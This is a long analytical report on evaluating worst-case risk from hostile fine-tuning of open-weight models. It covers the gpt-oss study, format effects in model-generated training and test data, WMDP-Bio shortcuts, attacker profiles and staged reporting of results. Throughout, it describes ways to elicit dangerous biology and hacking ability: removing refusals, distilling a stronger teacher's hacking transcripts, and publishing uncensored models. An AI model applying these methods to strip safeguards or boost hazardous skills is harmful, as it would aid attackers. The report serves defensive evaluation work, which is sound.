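Without such a comparison, the low scores on protocol faults have several possible explanations. The generated set may have been too small or had too many wrong answers. The planted mistakes may have been unlike those in the tests. The model may have lacked facts that practice at finding mistakes would not supply, or the skill may have been beyond a model of its size. Only the limit on model size would be reassuring for a worst-case estimate, because under the other explanations an attacker with better data might do better.

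### Imitating successful hacking

In cybersecurity, the researchers tested generated data more directly, and it did not help. They used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text.

The researchers trained the model mainly by reinforcement learning on 264 challenges, most of them at high-school or college level. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, where the trained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, the trained model scored three percentage points below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where every model scored zero without hints.

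They then tried training gpt-oss to imitate an unreleased precursor of o3. They had the precursor attempt some of the easier training challenges, kept the transcripts of that model's successful attempts, and trained gpt-oss to reproduce them. This brought no improvement.

One possible reason was a mismatch in style between teacher and student, as Woodward and colleagues suspected in their physics experiments. Wallace and colleagues therefore had gpt-oss rewrite each message in the transcripts in its own words and trained on the result. That did not help either, which suggests that unfamiliar wording was not the main obstacle. Rewording left the teacher's steps unchanged, so the approach itself may still have been hard for the student to copy.

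The researchers also let the model choose the best of several possible next steps and retry each challenge many times. None of the additional methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss level with o3. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each.

Training the model not to refuse and giving it a web browser helped most in biology but made little difference in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of its attempts, and it found something useful with it in only 4%. Its failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long computer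 tasks, so the researchers were not surprised that more hacking practice added little.

Filtering a stronger model's transcripts for success on easier challenges tends to select attempts that went smoothly, so a student model trained on them gets fewer examples of how to recover when something goes wrong. This may make the transcripts less useful for teaching persistence, but the study did not test this explanation.

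Generated transcripts can still be useful for training models on computer tasks. Sonwane and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4's successful bug fixes. The trained model solved 54.6% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for a model of its size. The gpt-oss result is probably more relevant to student models that have already had a lot of training on similar tasks.

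### Why the estimate may be too low

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why an attacker might get better performance from the model than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and did not cover all the relevant skills. The cybersecurity data, for example, included many exercises on breaking codes but none on unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model only simple tools, although earlier work had shown that dividing a task among several cooperating models can help.

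OpenAI did not restore the documents it had filtered out of the model's original training data. It had removed hazardous material, especially on biology, and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology collections. Fine-tuning by reward mostly improves how a model uses what it already knows, so training on the missing documents might have raised the model's scores further.

The researchers checked whether the reduced biology data had held gpt-oss back by comparing the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. They gave o4-mini the same training against refusals. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, as they did on general ones. This suggests that halving the biology text did little to weaken gpt-oss in biology, and that an attacker might not gain much by adding ordinary biology text back. The comparison is weaker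 evidence about the hazardous documents, because the researchers do not say that o4-mini had learned from them.

The researchers did not give DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or Alibaba's open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. That would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They also warn that a series of releases could add a lot of risk even if each one adds only a little.

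Outsiders cannot tell how close the trained model came to the High level. When METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, the company replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. METR counted its request as only partly met.

### What has changed since August 2025

The study's main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High level in both fields. That was reassuring in August 2025, but o3 is no longer close to the most capable model. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). Later in 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", a level above High, in cybersecurity.

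Some newer cybersecurity tests also avoid planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, includes challenges of this kind on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none at the highest level. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14% to 17% at each of the first three levels. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The tests differ in other ways too, but the model could clearly score perfectly on known flaws and still fail on real systems.

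Open-weight models have also improved. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind the leading closed models in 2026. So the fact that extra training didn't make gpt-oss dangerous in 2025 is little evidence of what similar training would do to the best open-weight models now.

Comparable accounts from other developers are hard to find. Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, have since endorsed this kind of test in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which calls worst-case evaluations with hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". The framework also describes how Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, with selected security partners testing it before the company published the weights. But it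 does not describe the data for any hostile fine-tuning, so it does not show how much generated examples contribute.

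## When scores rise without new knowledge

Training on generated questions can raise a student model's score even if the model learns nothing about the subject. It may have learned how such questions are usually built, which of four options tends to be right, or how long an answer should be. A rise that comes from familiarity with the test's form is a format effect. An evaluator who mistakes it for knowledge will overestimate what the model learned from the documents, and perhaps how dangerous the model is.

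### One teacher's habits

Suppose a teacher model writes 5,000 questions about bread, most of them starting with "Why". The right option is usually a long, careful sentence ("It slows the yeast, although the dough still rises"), and the wrong ones are short ("It kills the yeast"). Every problem has one cause and includes exactly the details needed to find it. All the facts may be correct, but a student model trained on these questions also learns that long options are right and that every detail matters. A real baker might write only "my loaf came out odd again", without giving the kitchen temperature. Another 5,000 questions from the same teacher would repeat these patterns.

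Some of these habits are easy to measure. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put the right answer at B, while Gemini models tended to put it at B or C. Nearly all the models put it at D too rarely. Evaluators can correct this by shuffling the options.

Differences in wording are harder to remove. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did significantly better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer position, and larger models tended to do better. The highest score, 58.5%, was on HellaSwag, a four-option test about everyday situations. It was the only test in the study where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. A training set could have a similar flaw if the teacher model copies each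 right answer from the source document and invents the three wrong ones.

Model-written problems can also be too simple. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. After several rounds of revising the instructions, 72.8% of the negation questions and 88.7% of the quantity questions met the original guidelines. The model also made small edits to passages to change the right answer, and language researchers generally preferred these to edits by people. But the human edits were harder for other models, and the models ranked differently on the two versions. Gill and colleagues think the model's edits followed the guidelines so well because they were simple.

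People may not notice that a model wrote a question. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* describes a mock medical exam with 24 questions by GPT-4o and 24 by people. The 128 students and doctors who took it got 67% of the GPT-4o questions right and 65% of the others, and could not tell which were which. Experts had reviewed the questions, and the sample was small. A model-written question can also be as hard for people as a human-written one and still contain hints that only a model picks up.

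The evidence that generated data makes student models rely more on shortcuts is less clear. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) tested whether models assume that one sentence follows from another because the two share words. In most settings, further training on the original data helped more, or did less harm, than further training on generated data. But the generated data did not increase the models' use of the shortcut as much as the researchers had expected.

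### Copying a stronger model's style

In 2023, many people in the industry believed that small open-weight models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of training data. The results at first looked excellent, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

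The results were different on tests of factual knowledge. The table shows how two sizes of LLaMA, an early open-weight model from Meta, scored on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31.

| What the student trained on | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17 | 20 |
| A broad mix of ChatGPT's answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

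The students trained on the broad mix had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters who did not know the subject often mistook a confident tone for accuracy, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

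Form can lower a score as well as raise it. Gudibande and colleagues think the broad mix lowered scores partly because its conversational style did not match the tests. Form may also explain some of the gain from the 6,000 similar questions. The test accepted only exact matches, so a student could have gained just by learning to answer in two or three words. Because the prompts included no sample questions to show the expected form, it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the gain came from form and how much from knowledge.

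Later work showed that copying a teacher's style can help a student when that style includes a way of reasoning. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained students on long solutions to mathematics problems. Students trained only on solutions with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on correct ones, a stronger version of Li and colleagues' finding. Many solutions to 500 problems worked about as well as a few solutions to each of 16,000. Students also improved after training only on problems they could already solve.

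Yu and colleagues conclude that the students mainly learned habits such as breaking a problem into parts and following a long argument through. Their higher scores reflect a real improvement in mathematics, though not knowledge of new facts. In a field that depends on many separate facts, 500 questions would leave most of them out, however many solutions each question had.

A model can also lose good habits when it is trained on another model's solutions. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B originally went back over its steps in every solution, about 12 times per 1,000 tokens. The researchers then trained it on 40,000 chemistry solutions by Kimi K3, a larger model that seldom did this. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B went back over its steps in only 12.6% of its solutions. Kimi K3 may have done so rarely because it was shown the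 right answer before it wrote each solution and was told to explain concisely under fixed headings.

### Practice with the form of a test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much scores can rise from practice with a type of test. It compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around the time developers began adding more test-like material to pretraining. Among models trained with the same amount of compute, the newer ones scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

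The researchers then gave all the models the same practice. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. After that, the newer models' advantage disappeared. In a separate experiment, practice alone raised the older models' scores by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The mathematics practice had about 600,000 examples, so it may have taught the models some mathematics too.

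In another experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed only the form of the questions. On two tests that do not normally show models the answer options, newer models did no better than older ones. When the same questions came with four lettered options, the newer models had a large lead.

Low scores before practice can also be misleading. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave models practice on a test's own questions, with the official answer to only one of them. For the rest, they rewarded whichever answer a model gave most often. Before practice, fine-tuned versions of a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 27 points higher on average than the original, but afterwards the gap almost vanished. On a test of clinical cases, practice made untuned models about as accurate as doctors, so their first scores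 had greatly understated their ability.

Models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger teacher, were an exception and kept their advantage after all the models had been trained on the task. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that a strong teacher can improve a student model's reasoning as well as familiarise it with the task.

### A biology test without its questions

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on format effects in a hazardous field, although the study was about whether a developer could keep an open-weight model ignorant of dangerous biology by removing related documents from its original training data. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. They compared what the models knew using WMDP-Bio, a public proxy test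 with 1,273 four-option questions written by subject experts.

Always picking the longest option on this test gives a score of 46%. Suppose a student knows the answer to a share k of the questions and is right on a share g of the others:

score = k + (1 − k) × g

A student that knows 20% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest will score 40%. If it learns to pick the longest option instead, and this works as well on the questions it doesn't know as on the whole test, it will score about 57% without learning any biology.

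O'Brien and colleagues then gave three open-weight models the answer options without the questions. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%, compared with 25% for guessing. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 31.81% of the test. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they probably used many of the same hints. The researchers treated the 405 as open to shortcuts and used the other 868 as a stricter test.

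| Original training data | All questions, % | 405 shortcut questions, % | Other 868, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 |
| Weaker filter | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 |
| Stronger filter | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 |

Even the model with the strongest filter got almost half of the shortcut questions right. But these questions also measure some knowledge, because the unfiltered model's lead was larger on them (17 to 24 points) than on the rest (about 9 points). A model that knows the field may recognise the only true statement among four without seeing the question. Removing all 405 shortcut questions therefore makes the test stricter but discards some evidence of knowledge.

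### False biology and higher scores

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to further reduce filtered models' knowledge by training them on false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite 24,453 biology documents in two ways. One version had errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other changed the text radically and kept referring to high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of training.

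The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They seemed to slightly slow later attempts to teach the models real biology, but the researchers found no convincing advantage over filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the "biology-flavored" text made the models more attuned to the subject's concepts, which helped them exploit hints in the tests. Similarly, someone who reads a lot of bad advice about bread will still notice that gluten appears alongside kneading and yeast alongside gas, and can use this to rule out odd-sounding answers. They also suspect that the documents failed to give the models coherent false beliefs because Claude had altered each document separately.

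Alternatively, some true facts may have survived the rewriting, especially in the version with subtle errors, in which case the scores would reflect a little real learning. Under either explanation, a higher score after training does not show that the generated data was accurate.

In a separate check, practice with multiple-choice questions raised scores only slightly. The researchers trained two of their models on 98,764 questions from other tests, after removing any that might teach relevant biology. Scores on the stricter version of WMDP-Bio rose by 2.07 points for the unfiltered model and 1.96 for a filtered one. The researchers concluded that the filtered model's low score came from a lack of subject knowledge, not unfamiliarity with the format.

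Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a gain of about 9 points on MMLU from much the same practice material. The gain in *Deep Ignorance* was probably smaller because its models had already trained on billions of tokens of instructions and questions, many of them multiple choice. Most current models have also had a lot of such practice, so general practice would probably raise their scores by something closer to the smaller figure.

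Training on one teacher's questions could still have a larger effect. The two-point gain was measured on a version of the test without its most obvious shortcuts, and a model trained on questions from many sources doesn't learn one author's habits. Practice on general questions also leaves out the subject's vocabulary, which the false documents may have supplied.

### When one teacher writes both the training data and the test

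For another part of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. It was told to write questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well with the abstracts, so they could understand and use biology they had not learned. This means their weaker results without the abstracts were mostly due to missing knowledge.

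Claude's habits were not a serious problem in that comparison, because the models had trained on text from other sources. The risk is much greater when the same teacher model writes both the training examples and the test. Both will tend to cover the same kinds of fact, use the same wording, and have the same differences between right and wrong options. They may also share the teacher's factual errors.

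*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) shows how large the resulting gap can be for image classifiers trained on pictures from various generators. One classifier recognised 97.6% of new pictures from the generator that made its training pictures but only 15.0% of real photographs, compared with 73.0% for a classifier trained on photographs. The paper suggests that generated pictures of different things are easier to tell apart than photographs are. The gap may be smaller for text, but tidy model-written questions could have a similar effect.

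Language models can also have an advantage on tests they wrote themselves. *Silencer* (2025) reports this in mathematics and language understanding, although some models scored lower than they should have on model-written tests. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) warns that the bias may grow when the model that wrote the test also grades it. A student model that has learned its teacher's habits could gain part of the teacher's advantage.

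Model-written tests can still be useful for ranking models. *SHELF* (2026) cites work by Majurski and Matuszek showing that tests written by a model from real documents can rank models in the same order as tests prepared by people. But a test can rank models correctly and still score them all too high, and a worst-case estimate depends on how capable a model is, not only on its rank.

### Separating form from content

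Evaluators can measure a format effect by training a second copy of the student on a comparison set with the same form as the real training set but irrelevant content. If the real set is about bread, the same teacher could write an equal number of questions about clocks, with the same length, phrasing and style of options. Both copies then take the same test about bread.

Suppose the student scores 40% before training, 46% after training on the comparison set and 51% after training on the real set:

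gain from form = 46 − 40 = 6 points

gain from content = 51 − 46 = 5 points

So only 5 of the 11 points reflect content. An evaluator who credited the documents with the whole rise would overestimate their effect by a factor of more than two. The split is approximate because form and content can reinforce each other. Chance also affects the scores. On a test with 1,000 questions, the difference between two independent scores near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, though it is usually smaller when both copies answer the same questions.

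The choice of comparison subject also matters. A student trained on questions about pastry would learn some facts about bread, which would hide part of the gain from content. Questions about clocks would avoid this but would not make the student familiar with words such as "gluten" and "proof". To measure the effect of that familiarity, evaluators could train a third copy on questions about bread with false answers. If it scored 48%, two of the five points would probably come from familiarity with the subject's language, as O'Brien and colleagues suspected in biology. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the false answers themselves could have lowered it.

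The six points gained from form may still matter for risk, because they could reflect knowledge that the student already had but did not use well before practice, as with the clinical cases. They could also reflect tricks such as picking the longest option, which would not help anyone bake a loaf. Further tests can help distinguish these explanations.

*Artifacts or Abduction* recommends reporting a model's score when it sees only the answer options, as a stricter baseline than chance. Evaluators can run this test before and after training. If the score rises from 30% to 45%, the student has probably learned to exploit hints in the options, though new knowledge could also help it recognise true statements. Evaluators can also change a suspected hint directly. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) made one option longer without adding useful information. In a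 test about baking bread, "It feeds the yeast" could become "It feeds the yeast, as generations of bakers have found in kitchens around the world". A student that switches to this answer is relying on length.

O'Brien and colleagues adapted 1,076 of the WMDP-Bio questions so that the model never saw the options together. They measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable as its choice. They left out questions that make no sense without a list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on this version, compared with 34% to 35% on the stricter multiple-choice version. A model may still give an answer a high probability because it sounds typical of the subject. Asking the model to write its own answer avoids this and is closer to how an attacker would use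 it, but someone then has to grade the answers.

Evaluators can set some source documents aside before the teacher starts writing, then test the student on facts that appear only in those documents. If the score on these facts rises as much as the score on facts in the training set, the student has probably learned the form of the test or become better at using what it already knew. This comparison works only if the facts are absent from the training set. Almost any baking manual says that salt slows yeast, so setting aside one manual would not hide that fact.

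**Tests written by people.** A human author is unlikely to have the same habits as the teacher, so practice with the teacher's questions gives the student less of an unfair advantage. TroubleshootingBench goes further by using protocols that were not available online. But people also leave hints, as the experts who wrote WMDP-Bio did. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* studied university exams written by 50 members of staff and found that 20.6% of the multiple-choice questions had the flaw "longest response is correct". Tests written by people therefore need the same check with the questions removed.

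## Whether an attacker could produce the same data

A high score after training is a realistic worst case only if an attacker could get training data as good as the evaluators'. Evaluators usually have better teacher models, more expert help and more money than an attacker, but much less time, so their score may overstate or understate the risk.

### What evaluators have and attackers may lack

A developer can generate training data with teacher models that nobody else has. In the gpt-oss study, the hacking transcripts came from an unreleased precursor of o3, and OpenAI also had a helpful-only version of o3. This advantage matters more in biology, where public models refuse far more often, than in hacking, where the public version of o3 refused only 0.7% of the test tasks.

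Developers can also pay specialists to prepare and check the data. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has. They think this helps them estimate the upper limit of the risk from novices. OpenAI's High level in biology is about help for novices, but the attacker in the study can train a large model and collect specialist data. The person who trains the model would therefore normally not be the novice who uses it.

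The study's attacker, with a seven-figure computing budget, is also rich by historical standards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million in 2026 prices on its chemical weapons programme.

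An attacker who had an unrestricted teacher model might not bother to train a student model. The trained gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, so an attacker with a helpful-only o3 would usually have got better results by asking it directly.

This objection is weaker if the attacker's access to the teacher is temporary. A company that closes a customer's account cannot take back a student model that runs on a private computer. Training by reward can also make a student more capable than its teacher, as it could in principle with o3's altered protocols. The objection is strongest for a student that imitates a much stronger teacher.

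Evaluators can also make as many failed attempts as they like. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded attacker might manage hundreds of attempts at a hacking task in private, for example when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### Open-weight models as teachers

A private teacher model's advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so by mid-2026 anyone with enough computing power could probably run a better teacher for hacking than o3. The gap in biology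 may be different.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, raised the level of open-weight models again. Moonshot released it as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart. The technology news site TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published the weights under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute the model.

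The two institutes tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

A model's skill as an attacker only roughly indicates its value as a teacher. Writing questions from a document takes less skill than doing the work the document describes, and K3 has already served as the teacher in the chemistry experiment with Qwen3-8B. Producing hacking transcripts takes more skill, because evaluators usually keep only the teacher's successes. In 41 tasks on flaws in a web browser component, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

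In other hacking tests, however, K3 was much more reliable on long tasks than earlier open-weight models, partly because it recovered from failed approaches, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. A student model could learn how to recover from failed approaches by training on transcripts from such a model.

So far, developers can only partly hold back an open-weight model's abilities in a hazardous field. Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still did better than K3.

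Refusals are a smaller obstacle than a lack of ability. Wallace and colleagues point out that by 2025 people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, a 2026 study, found that people can get part of the benefit of an unrestricted teacher model without having one.

Finally, the data has to be made only once. If one capable group publishes a dataset, other people can train on it without needing the teacher model or the documents, and without repeating the checks. If the group publishes the trained student model, other people only have to run it. Evaluators should then compare their data with what the most capable group willing to share could make, even if the eventual attacker has few skills.

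It is hard to know whether such a group exists. Many people remove refusals from models and publish the result, probably because doing so is cheap and has lawful uses. A good dataset in a hazardous field costs much more, and anyone who made one would have stronger reasons to keep it secret. The spread of models without refusals is therefore only weak evidence that models trained on such a dataset would spread as freely.

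### Time after release

Evaluators often have only weeks to work with a model, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep training it for years, using better methods and data from teacher models that did not exist at the time of the evaluation.

This weakens Clymer's argument for an upper limit on the risk, because evaluators who are more skilled than any attacker at the time may still do worse than an average attacker three years later.

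Small budgets can also make a test underestimate attackers, even on the day of release. Zhang cites work by AISI in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could generate more text on each attempt. Earlier tests with tight limits had therefore underestimated what an attacker could do by paying for more computing. Short sessions can have a similar effect, because participants who are new to a test environment may spend much of their time learning how it works, whereas a real attacker can learn beforehand.

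The understatement matters most, however, while the model is still among the best that people can download. By 2028, an attacker will probably be able to download a newer model that is more capable than a retrained version of an old one. Retraining the old one then adds little to the risk, unless the newer models are harder to obtain, too large to run or better protected against misuse.

### Six attributes of an attacker

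Whether evaluators have overstated or understated the risk depends on the attacker they assume, and developers often describe that attacker vaguely. Zhang examined the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that some describe attackers only as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", while others do not describe them at all. The American company Magic gives one of the clearest descriptions: a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and uses $1 million of computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little about the attackers they worry about, although they cannot withdraw a model after release.

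Zhang proposes describing every attacker by the same six attributes. Each attribute has four or five levels, for a total of 29. The table shows them with two of Zhang's examples, a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone and a group of five criminals who want money.

| Attribute | What it covers | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill at running, extending or altering AI models | Can run a model without outside help | Can build tools around a model |
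| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the hazardous field itself | Some specialist training | Knows the main concepts |
| Organisational capacity | How people divide and coordinate the work | Works alone | Small group, informal leadership |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already at hand | Shared university laboratory | Commercial tools and rented systems |
| Financial capacity | Money available for the project | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
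| Time horizon | Time spent, including preparation | One to six months | One day to one week |

These two attackers need different things from a model, though a policy might call both "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the field and mainly needs help with planning and logistics, which Zhang suggests testing with planning tasks and with participants who have expertise. The criminals lack knowledge, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model can supply it. Questions and answers generated from documents mostly teach facts, so they would probably make a model more useful to the criminals than to the researcher.

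Neither attacker could repeat OpenAI's training. On Zhang's scale, the ability to alter a model's parameters starts at the fourth of five levels of technical sophistication. The researcher is at the second level and the group at the third. Zhang also estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs $1 million to $10 million, which is beyond both budgets. A published model that is already trained would help both attackers, because they can run one, but a published dataset would not help them much, because they would still have to train a model on it.

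These boundaries are not firm. Smaller training runs can cost very little, like the $80 run that restored the missing knowledge of viral proteins. AI agents can also do much of the programming that fine-tuning used to require, and people can learn the skills or hire help. Zhang's highest financial level is based on few cases, and Zhang calls it preliminary.

The attacker in the gpt-oss study has the fourth level of technical sophistication and a budget in the same range as large-scale fine-tuning, but Wallace and colleagues do not specify how many people the attacker has or how long they can work. A lone engineer with a month and a team of twenty with a year could both fit the description, and the team could collect and check far more data.

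### Reporting the result in stages

Evaluators can report how the score after training changes as they add one resource at a time, starting with the easiest to get, because a single score cannot apply to all these attackers. The invented scores below are for a model tested on problems with failed loaves. Each row adds one resource to the row above.

| Version of the model | Score, % | Gain, points | Who could reach it |
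|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 30 | – | Anyone who can run it |
| Without refusals | 38 | 8 | Anyone who finds or makes such a version |
| Trained on raw documents | 41 | 3 | Someone who can fine-tune and has the documents |
| Trained on data from a publicly available teacher | 45 | 4 | The same person, with the means to run the teacher |
| Trained on data from a private teacher | 49 | 4 | The developer, or someone with the same access |

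The score rises by 19 points, and the private teacher adds 4 of them, or 21%. If the evaluators reported only the 49%, they would overstate by 4 points what a skilled attacker without a private teacher could achieve. They would overstate by 11 points the score available to an attacker who can find a version without refusals but cannot train one. But if somebody publishes a trained model that scores 45%, anyone who can run it gets that score.

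An attacker with the raw documents would probably try both training the model on them and letting it search them. In the EntiGraph experiment, training on raw text alone made the student slightly worse, while letting the model search the same texts helped a lot. If the evaluators try only training at the raw-document stage, they will overestimate the value of generated data.

The size of each gain also depends on the order of the stages. Suppose the evaluators add the private teacher's data directly after removing refusals, and the score jumps from 38% to 48%. Adding the raw documents then raises it to 49%, and the public teacher's data adds nothing. The model and the final score are the same as before, but the private teacher now accounts for 10 points instead of 4, because its examples contain much of what the documents and the public teacher would otherwise have supplied. An attacker who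 already has everything else would therefore gain 4 points from a private teacher, while one who has only a model without refusals would gain 10.

Evaluators who want a single figure for each resource can average its gain over every order in which the resources could be added, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. With four resources, this requires scores for all 16 combinations, 11 more than the table contains, and most of those would need a separate training run. For release decisions, a single order based on how easily attackers can get each resource is more useful, because each score then corresponds to a recognisable kind of attacker.

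Chance can produce differences as small as the last two gains even on a test with 1,000 questions, so evaluators should report the margin of error for each stage. A comparison set with irrelevant content would show how much of the gain came from practice with the test's format.

The division between public and private teachers also goes out of date. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a public teacher could soon produce data as good as the private teacher's, and the attacker in the fourth row could then reach the 49%. Evaluators should therefore name the public teacher they used and give the date. They should not dismiss the last 4 points as achievable only by a developer.

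Wallace and colleagues reported three such stages for gpt-oss: the released model, the helpful-only version and the fully trained one.

### From model scores to people

A score of 49% does not measure what a person could do with the model. Developers have had to make decisions without knowing this. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Two trials published in 2026, one on computers and one in a laboratory, measured how much models from around mid-2025 helped novices with biology tasks.

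*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the first trial, which used tasks done on computers. Its lead author is not the Zhang who proposed the six attributes. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer coding task each, with or without AI. The trial had eight sets of tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants with AI could consult several leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers.

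AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

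AI did not improve scores on one of the eight sets, a long virology task. Participants scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference that was not significant. Both groups had received the main research paper on the subject, so AI may have helped on the other sets largely by finding the right information. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, which makes the result less reliable.

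The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. The novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, 28% to 21%, but a few participants had found questions from that test online. If novices fail to get a model's best answer, or do not recognise it, they will miss part of any gain from training on generated data.

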